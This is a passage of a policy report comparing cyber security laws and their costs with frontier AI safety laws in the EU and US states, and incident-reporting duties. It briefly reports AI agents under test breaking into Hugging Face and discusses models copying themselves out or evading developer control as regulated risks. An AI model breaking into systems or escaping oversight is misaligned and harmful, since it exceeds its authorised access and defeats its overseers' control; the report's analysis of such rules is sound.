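The largest figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Assessing the Economic Impact of EU Initiatives on Cybersecurity* (2023), a study that the consultancy did for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Another comes from *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024), a survey of organisations across the EU for ENISA. A third comes from *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024), in which ONCD, the White House's cyber office, summarised responses to a consultation.

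| Figure | Source and sponsor | Method | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 costs firms €31.2 billion a year | Frontier Economics, for Huawei | Estimate of the extra staff, services, software and hardware that firms need | Regulation: the cost of one law |
| 89% of organisations need more security staff for NIS2; 34% of small and medium-sized firms can't ask for the extra budget they need | Drougkas and colleagues, for ENISA | Survey of 1,350 organisations, 50 in each member state | Regulation: the demands of one law |
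| Many security chiefs in US finance spend 30% to over 50% of their time on compliance | ONCD, quoting a financial industry council | Comment in a public consultation | Regulation: all compliance work, duplicated or not |

The €31.2 billion annual cost averages about €195,000 for each of the roughly 160,000 organisations that NIS2 covers. Frontier Economics warned that NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act might duplicate each other, but it did not estimate the Act's costs, so the total can't include any duplicated work between the two laws.

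The estimate may also be too high. It equals 0.31% of turnover in the affected sectors, where firms spent an average of 0.52% of turnover on security in 2020, so it implies a rise of about 60% in security spending. According to the OECD, the European Commission had forecast increases of only 12% in sectors that the 2016 directive already covered and up to 22% in new ones. Huawei also had an interest in the result, because the study argues against national laws that let governments exclude suppliers on political grounds, and several governments have restricted Huawei's equipment.

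Others have since given Frontier Economics' €31.2 billion estimate a different meaning. *The Download* (2024), from the technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, combined it with Commission data and concluded that NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act would cost industry €60.2 billion. Under the words "Hiring lawyers, not cyber experts", it argued that this money should go towards training and hiring cyber experts, but part of Frontier Economics' estimate is the cost of hiring cyber experts. The OECD cites the €31.2 billion in its account of how fragmentation affects firms, although they would face this cost even if NIS2 were the EU's only cyber security law.

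In ENISA's survey, Drougkas and colleagues also asked about the Cyber Resilience Act and DORA. Among the organisations concerned, 85% expected to need more staff for the Cyber Resilience Act and 84% for DORA. Because they asked about each law separately, the answers don't show whether a bank could hire one engineer to deal with both laws. The organisations mostly wanted engineers and security operations staff rather than lawyers, and 38% expected to need no extra budget for NIS2.

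A year later, Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) addressed fragmentation more directly in *NIS Investments 2025*. They asked 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations, about the main obstacle to implementing NIS2. The complexity of rules across jurisdictions came second with 23%, behind operational constraints such as old systems, with 27%. Differing rules are therefore a common complaint, but most respondents named a different main obstacle.

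The American figure comes from an industry comment, not a government finding, and covers one heavily regulated sector. According to the news site MeriTalk, an executive of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, gave Congress an even higher figure, saying that cyber teams in finance spend more than 70% of their time on compliance. Neither figure separates duplicate work from useful work. A team that tests its backups because a law requires it is also improving security.

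### How much does duplicate reporting cost?

The nearest thing to an official estimate of duplication is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for a single-entry point for incident reports. The calculation goes as follows:

1. At least 160,000 organisations have reporting duties under more than one EU law.
2. Each has an average of 1.18 incidents a year, which makes 188,800 incidents.
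3. Reporting one incident takes 12 hours of staff time, worth about €440.
4. Reporting every incident would therefore cost about €83 million a year.
5. A single-entry point would halve this, saving €41.5 million.

Even the full saving of €83 million is less than 0.3% of Frontier Economics' estimate for NIS2. If firms kept reporting as rarely as they did in 2024, when ENISA's platform collected 1,340 reports, the saving would be only €294,800 a year. That wouldn't pay for the eight staff ENISA would need to maintain the portal, although the European Commission also expects national authorities to save money.

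These numbers are rough. The incident rate comes from a survey by Cloudflare, which sells security services, and many of the incidents may be too minor to report. On the other hand, the €440 figure leaves out legal advice and software. Small firms told the European Commission that reporting an incident could cost them from €500 to €35,000.

The assumption that costs would halve is also doubtful. The portal would let firms submit information once, but staff would still have to work out which laws apply and collect the facts that each requires. The 12 hours include both tasks. The estimate leaves out duplicate risk assessments and audits, so it covers only part of the cost of fragmentation.

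### Did security suffer?

At €440 each, the payment firm's seven reports would cost about €3,000, which is trivial compared with the damage from a ransomware attack. Companies have a stronger complaint about timing, because the people who write the reports are often also dealing with the attack. In the earlier example, three reports fell due between hours 81 and 102, while staff were still working on a fix.

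Companies raised this problem at a meeting with the European Commission in October 2025. In a survey that the Commission cites, 82% of organisations said they must notify more than one authority of an incident, and 21% said they must notify five. The OECD reports similar complaints from the United States, where the Government Accountability Office found that firms may move people hired for their security skills into compliance work. A US presidential advisory committee on telecommunications said that security teams often choose controls to avoid trouble with regulators rather than to reduce the most serious risks.

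Reporting plausibly diverts staff during an attack, but the evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from companies that would like fewer obligations. None of these sources compares how quickly firms contain attacks when they must file one report versus several. Reporting also doesn't seem to be organisations' main worry. In the survey by Drougkas and colleagues, only 4% expected it to be among the hardest NIS2 duties, compared with 49% for handling vulnerabilities. However, respondents were asked about only one law, and most had not yet had to apply it.

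Some respondents to the ONCD consultation went further, claiming that complying with several regimes had reduced their overall spending on security programmes. European data show no general fall in security budgets. According to Drougkas and colleagues, security's share of IT spending rose from 7.1% to 9% in a year, and Philippou and colleagues found that it then stayed at 9%. But the share of IT staff who work in security has fallen to 10.6%. Philippou and colleagues attribute this largely to faster growth in IT teams, and possibly to a shortage of skilled people. If paperwork is also growing, security teams could have less time for security even though budgets have risen, but the surveys don't record how staff divide their time.

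Another argument is that fragmentation encourages *regulatory arbitrage*, in which companies move to the country with the weakest rules. The OECD warns that governments might then lower their standards to attract business. Many of the organisations NIS2 covers, such as hospitals and water companies, can't easily move because they need to be near the people they serve. A cloud provider can move more easily, because which country supervises it depends mainly on where it makes its security decisions. It might only need to relocate a few managers to change supervisor.

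However, the OECD names no company that has moved for this reason. Many American technology companies chose Ireland as their European base long before NIS2, so Ireland's delay in passing its NIS2 law can't explain that choice. The OECD also acknowledges that strong security can be a competitive advantage, which would give companies a reason not to seek out the weakest rules.

The blind-spot argument is that fragmentation keeps authorities from hearing about some incidents. The gap between 1,340 reports in 2024 and an estimated 188,800 incidents is poor evidence of under-reporting, because the law doesn't require firms to report every incident and most member states had not yet transposed NIS2. However, the European Commission cites complex requirements and limited awareness of the rules as perceived causes of under-reporting.

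There is better evidence that blind spots arise where no law applies. Philippou and colleagues found that 81% of organisations exchange information about threats in some way. But in sectors that the 2016 directive did not cover, such as waste water and public administration, at least half exchange none. Extending the law to these sectors could reduce the blind spots, even if it creates more overlap.

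### Did the rules improve security?

The rules have influenced spending. In the survey by Philippou and colleagues, 70% of organisations named compliance as a main reason for their security investments. 41% said the investments had improved risk management, 35% said they had sped up incident detection, and 26% said they had improved incident response. Only 4% had seen no measurable improvement.

Organisations in sectors that the 2016 directive covered also rated their own ability to detect and respond to attacks higher, at an average of 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.3 in newly covered sectors, according to Drougkas and colleagues. The directive may not explain the gap, since the EU regulated some relatively advanced sectors first. Regulation doesn't guarantee a high score either, since organisations in financial market infrastructure, which the 2016 directive also covered, rated their risk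 management at only 5.5.

Banks are some evidence against the claim that overlapping rules weaken security. They complain more than most about overlap, yet they gave themselves the highest scores of any sector. Philippou and colleagues also found that banking was the only sector where organisations felt adequately prepared for an attack through a supplier. Banks have more money than most organisations and have long been targets, so they might have scored even higher under simpler rules. Still, heavy overlap evidently doesn't prevent an organisation from taking security seriously.

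The results are worse for patching, where the survey covered actual practice. In 2022, 56% of organisations took more than a month to install critical patches. In the 2025 survey, 63% took a month or longer. The samples differ, so patching may not have become slower, but there is no sign that it has become much faster. Nearly a third of organisations had not tested or assessed their security in the previous year. ENISA also has a stake in the EU's cyber rules and relies on self-reported data, which are further reasons to treat the favourable results with caution.

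### How could researchers isolate the effect of fragmentation?

The OECD found no study that directly quantifies how fragmented cyber security rules affect innovation. It uses broader research on complex regulation to infer that fragmented rules may slow innovation.

Economists have, however, separated the effect of having several regulators from the effect of having a lot of regulation, using data on American companies. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, found that when several federal agencies oversee the same issue, companies have higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fewer companies enter the industry, and small ones are more likely to leave. In an earlier version of the paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) explain the method:

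1. They used software to sort the US government's daily journal, which publishes every agency's rules and notices, into 100 topics.
2. They scored each topic by how widely responsibility is spread. A topic that one agency handles alone scores 0, and one that two agencies share equally scores 0.5.
3. They gave each company an average of these scores, weighted by how much of its annual report concerns each topic. A company that devotes 60% of its report to the shared topic and 40% to the other would score 0.3.
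4. They compared companies in the same industry and followed each one over time, while controlling for the number of words of regulation on its topics.

The effects were modest. When fragmentation rose by one standard deviation, productivity fell by about 3% of a standard deviation the following year. The amount of regulation had no clear effect on productivity, although it did slow growth. Fragmentation had weaker effects when agencies issued documents jointly, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent rules do more harm than duplicate ones. If this holds in Europe, conflicting definitions of an incident may matter more than repeated forms. But the study covers all federal regulation and doesn't measure security.

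A similar study of EU cyber security would have to compare firms that face the same security requirements under different numbers of regimes. Comparing Finland, where NIS2 already applies, with France, where it doesn't, would show only the effect of NIS2.

The proposed single-entry point would provide a better test, because it would reduce the number of submissions without changing the legal duties behind them. Researchers could compare firms that report under several laws with firms that report under one, before and after the entry point opens, by recording the hours staff spend on reports, the time they take to contain an attack and the number of incidents they report. If firms that report under several laws improved more, the likely reason would be fewer duplicate submissions.

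For audits and risk assessments, researchers could compare a hospital group operating in four countries with one of the same size operating in a single country. An independent team would test the security of both, since self-assessments might just reflect how much paperwork each group had completed. The two groups might differ in other ways, so the researchers would need many pairs, and would ideally begin before the national laws took effect.

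The EU is already revising its laws without this evidence. The European Parliament's research service thought the European Commission had made a strong case for its 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, but found several gaps in the analysis behind it, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. The Commission expects to evaluate NIS2 in 2027 and could use that evaluation to start recording the hours firms spend on duplicate work.

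## Which safety rules apply to frontier AI developers?

Four laws regulate frontier AI developers, or will from January 2027: the EU's AI Act and one state law each in California, New York and Illinois. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The three state laws require almost the same safety documents, often in the same words, and the EU requires similar ones. The rules differ more in which models they cover, who checks the developer's work and how much a violation can cost.

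### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as the models behind chatbots, and another for *high-risk AI systems*, which are applications in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices.

Providers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

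The act places further duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*. This is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use a model. It may harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, such as multiplying two numbers. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

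The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

A code of practice supplies the detail that these duties lack. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and asks companies to write a general safety framework and then a report on each model. It lists four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

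Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign all of it, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show compliance in some other way.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, handles most of this enforcement.

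The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for stand-alone applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The delay does not give frontier developers more time to comply with the rules for their models. It affects them only if they also sell a high-risk application, or if their customers build one and ask for help with the paperwork.

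### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the main duties in the Illinois act start a year later.

All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a start-up with few sales can be a large developer if a big company controls it.

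The laws also share a definition of *catastrophic risk*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI policy, contains the original version. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

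- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could easily find elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government.

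In all three states, large developers must publish a safety framework covering the same ten topics. The topics include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

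When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. A small developer's report need only contain basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models.

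None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. Developers choose the thresholds and precautions in their own frameworks, but breaking those frameworks is a violation. A detailed framework is therefore more useful to the public but riskier for the company, which could protect itself by promising less.

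Another weakness of the laws is that it is unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that ignored its duties. A developer with revenue of $100 million that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers.

The laws are so similar because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes, which she signed in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The professional services firm KPMG describes the final version as substantially different from the original, and Gluck's comparison shows that the changes brought it closer to California's SB 53.

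New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's opening claim to lead the world in AI, with the state's name changed, and keeps a reference to forecasting wildfires. Illinois modelled its act largely on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. European governments, by contrast, diverged even though they were all transposing NIS2.

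### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

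1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees them.

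The accord contained no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has reached a conclusion about its models.

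The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. State law might still make some of its promises enforceable. California prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announced that an outside auditor was checking its controls against biological weapons when it had hired no auditor, the state's attorney general could plausibly sue.

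The White House has also been working on a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Taking part is voluntary, and in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the details, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the vetting repeats tests that developers already run for the EU or under their own frameworks.

### Other jurisdictions

More laws may follow. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and cites, among other examples, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the American laws. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no fines. China plans a general AI law but has not passed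 one. Its existing rules require security assessments and registration for many AI services open to the public, though they focus more on the content a service gives users than on the computing power used to train its model.

### The rules side by side

| | EU: AI Act and code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | New models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Signed September 2026 |
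| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates; no revenue threshold | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | As California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | Six signatories |
| Risk | Systemic: large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Catastrophic: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage, in one incident | As California | As California | Includes cyber, biological and chemical risks |
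| Safety framework | Under the code, sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published from 2028 | Internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Outside check | Under the code, usually outside evaluators for each model | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law applies | Protection for staff who manage serious risks | None in the act | Protection for staff who manage serious risks | No legal protection |
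| Regulator | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | None |

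The difference in thresholds matters most for models just behind the frontier. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but doesn't count as a frontier model in any of the three states. As developers use more computing power, fewer new models from the leading companies will fall between the thresholds.

The definitions of risk would differ even if the thresholds matched. Suppose a model is very good at persuading people of false claims about an election. The EU's definition covers harm to society, and the code names harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. The state laws cover the same ability only if it could contribute to mass casualties or enormous damage in one of the three listed ways, which is unlikely.

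The EU can fine large developers far more than New York can. For a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. New York could demand at most $3 million for one repeated violation, which is 200 times less. A state can penalise several violations separately, but a rich developer will probably worry more about bad publicity from a state lawsuit than about the money.

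### A release in February 2027

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $10 billion has signed both the EU's code and the White House Accord. It plans to release a model in the EU and throughout the United States on 15 February 2027. The model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer is above every threshold. If nothing goes wrong, it owes the following documents.

| Document | When | To whom | Required by |
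|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of knowing, so probably in 2026 | European Commission | AI Act |
| Timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Public | Accord (voluntary) |
| Disclosure statement about the company | From 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois regulators, separately | RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Safety framework | In place before the release | Public; AI Office | SB 53, RAISE Act; EU code |
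| Transparency report | By the release | Public | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Model report | Normally by the release | AI Office | EU code |
| Technical documentation | By the release | AI Office, if it asks | AI Act |
| Information for companies that build on the model | By the release | Those companies | AI Act |
| Summary of training data | By the release | Public | AI Act |
| Copyright policy | By the release | Kept by the developer | AI Act |
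| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | All three state regulators | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |

The best candidate for a document that serves several regimes is the *system card*, a long report on a model's abilities and risks that leading developers already publish with a new release. All three state laws explicitly accept the required information as part of a system card. If the developer makes the card thorough enough, it can also serve as the model report for the EU:

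1. The developer writes a full report that meets the EU code. This covers manipulation, which the states don't ask about, as well as the weapons, cyber and control risks that they do.
2. It adds the basic facts that the states require, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way for people to contact the company. It also makes sure that the risk assessments use the states' definition of catastrophic risk.
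3. It sends the full version to the AI Office.
4. It removes trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the public version. The state laws allow this as long as the developer explains the redactions and keeps the original text for five years.
5. It publishes the result as its system card, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which only Illinois requires.

Between releases, a developer can use one safety framework to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU code now, and those of Illinois from 2028. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* each of the ten topics, while California and Illinois ask how they *approach* them. Gluck thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference. A cautious developer would write enough detail for New York and use the same text everywhere.

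The disclosure statements are about the company, so a system card can't replace them. They list the company's offices, contact people and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year, and both also require one whenever the information materially changes. Each state charges large developers a share of its administrative costs.

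For this release, New York and Illinois add fairly little to what California already requires. The developer also has to file two disclosure statements, pay two fees, put some of the text in a machine-readable format and send its summary of internal risks to two more offices. The EU adds much more, including the notice, the technical documentation and the summary of training data, none of which has an equivalent in the state laws.

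Even this simple case has complications. The transparency report that Illinois requires in February 2027 must summarise risk assessments carried out under the developer's safety framework, but Illinois itself doesn't require a framework until January 2028. This developer can use the framework it wrote for California.

The laws also differ on early access. If the developer lets university researchers study the model in January, that may already count as a release under California's law. California exempts access mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model, whereas the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts research. Many research projects would count as evaluation anyway, so the difference should seldom matter.

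A developer that updates a model needs to publish a new transparency report only if the update makes the model "substantially modified". Each developer judges this for itself and explains in its framework how it decides, so two companies could make the same kind of update and only one would have to publish a report.

### Harmonised laws or a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard, since frontier developers operate nationwide. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork". "Harmonized" fits the safety documents, which one team can write once for all three states, but "patchwork" better fits the duties around those documents,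 above all the audit.

**Audits** are the biggest difference between the states. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), earlier rules mostly relied on developers' own reports, and Illinois adds independent verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

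The Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements and assess its internal controls, but need not judge whether the model is safe enough to release. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore get a good report. The outside evaluators in the EU's code, by contrast, test the model itself.

The auditor that companies promised the White House is closer to the one Illinois requires, since both examine internal controls. A company that hires an auditor in December 2026 could perhaps keep that firm for Illinois in 2028, if the firm meets the state's conditions on independence and expertise. The company would then avoid paying two firms to examine the same controls. But Illinois also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, and auditors have much less experience with frontier AI than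 with company accounts.

**Whistleblower protection** is part of the California and Illinois laws but not the RAISE Act. Both states forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else has to rely on more general laws.

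California's whistleblower protection appears stronger as written. For example, if an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The Illinois act contains neither rule, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

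New York and Illinois require **registration**, but California doesn't. Both states' laws forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Unlike a licensing scheme, neither act makes a release depend on the regulator's approval of the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is too little to matter much to a company with $10 billion in revenue.

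The deadline for reporting serious incidents also differs by state. It is 15 days in most cases in California and 72 hours in the other two.

The three laws may diverge as the states update them. New York's regulator can write detailed rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. Illinois's agency will make its first recommendations by January 2029. The three acts don't require the states to coordinate these updates. If California raised its computing threshold to 10²⁷ operations and the other two kept theirs, this developer's new model would be a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in California.

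## What happens when an AI incident is also a cyber incident?

Cyber security law mostly requires the victim of an attack to report it, while AI law requires the developer of a model to report what the model did. Both kinds of law became relevant in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, and California's authorities say their law did not.

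### Where do the two bodies of law meet?

The AI Act has two security duties of its own. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, including AI-specific attacks such as *data poisoning*, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and the computers it runs on. The code of practice adds detail. According to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, signatories must at least defend their models against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a government. The code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider.

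These duties mainly protect AI from attackers. AI that attacks somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did, falls under the separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

A company whose product is also a high-risk AI system might have to prove its security twice, under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act largely prevents this. It treats the product as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirements if:

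1. the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements;
2. the manufacturer's procedures for handling flaws meet them too;
3. the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires.

A company that makes AI software for balancing power grids could therefore write one security risk assessment, as long as it covered data poisoning as well as ordinary software flaws. The company would still have to show separately that the system is accurate and robust. Nobody has had to rely on Article 12 yet, because neither law's requirements for such products apply before December 2027.

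Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover general-purpose models. A chatbot's phone app is probably a product under that Act, for the same reason a banking app is, and the servers that run the model may count as part of the product. The developer would then have to secure the same servers under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, with no similar rule to let compliance with one count towards the other.

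NIS2 has no category for AI developers, but it covers the cloud companies that host their models. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet may also count as a cloud provider, because the directive's preamble treats online software services as cloud computing. NIS2 can also affect developers indirectly, by requiring some of their customers to check their suppliers' security.

### A blackout under three laws

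Suppose that in 2028 attackers exploit a flaw in the grid-balancing software, corrupt its data and cause a serious blackout. Three laws could require reports:

- *NIS2*: the grid operator sends its first report to a CSIRT within 24 hours.
- *The Cyber Resilience Act*: the software company reports the exploited flaw to a CSIRT and ENISA, also within 24 hours.
- *The AI Act*: the software company reports a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within two days, if the disruption is serious and irreversible.

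An organisation using a high-risk AI system may also have to alert the system's provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft guidance from the European Commission says it must do so immediately, meaning within 24 hours.

To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of stand-alone high-risk systems to report only AI incidents that violate fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Those duties must be the provider's own, so the grid operator's reports under NIS2 would not excuse the software company. The company could cite its own reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, but these cover the flaw and its fix, and might include little about why the AI made a bad decision.

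Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 could reduce the overlap further. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission can limit how the act applies where a product law already contains equivalent AI requirements. The Commission must also ask standards bodies for technical standards that satisfy both kinds of law. Providers that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model will report serious incidents to the AI Office. A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool would therefore deal with one regulator for both the tool and the model.

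### When must a developer report an AI incident?

Deadlines for reporting AI incidents depend on the law and, in the EU, on the type of harm. Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to notify two offices, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Rules | Reportable event | First report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
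| AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of practice, for the same models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| | Serious cyber security breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | AI Office |
| | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
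| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer only 24 hours to tell a body that can respond, such as the police.

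The deadlines also start at different times. New York's 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, while California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that suspects on Monday that its model caused an incident, and confirms it on Thursday, could have to report to New York by Thursday, the same day the other two deadlines start to run.

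The EU gets fuller reports than the states do. Under the code, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports must explain the chain of events and the root cause. The state laws require little more than the date and a short description, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. New York will often hear of an incident before the AI Office does, but may learn less about it.

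A report under a cyber law is unlikely to satisfy the states' own reporting rules. All three states accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, but KPMG notes that the federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal cyber incident rule, which is still unfinished, has a much broader purpose, so it might not qualify.

### Does someone have to be hurt first?

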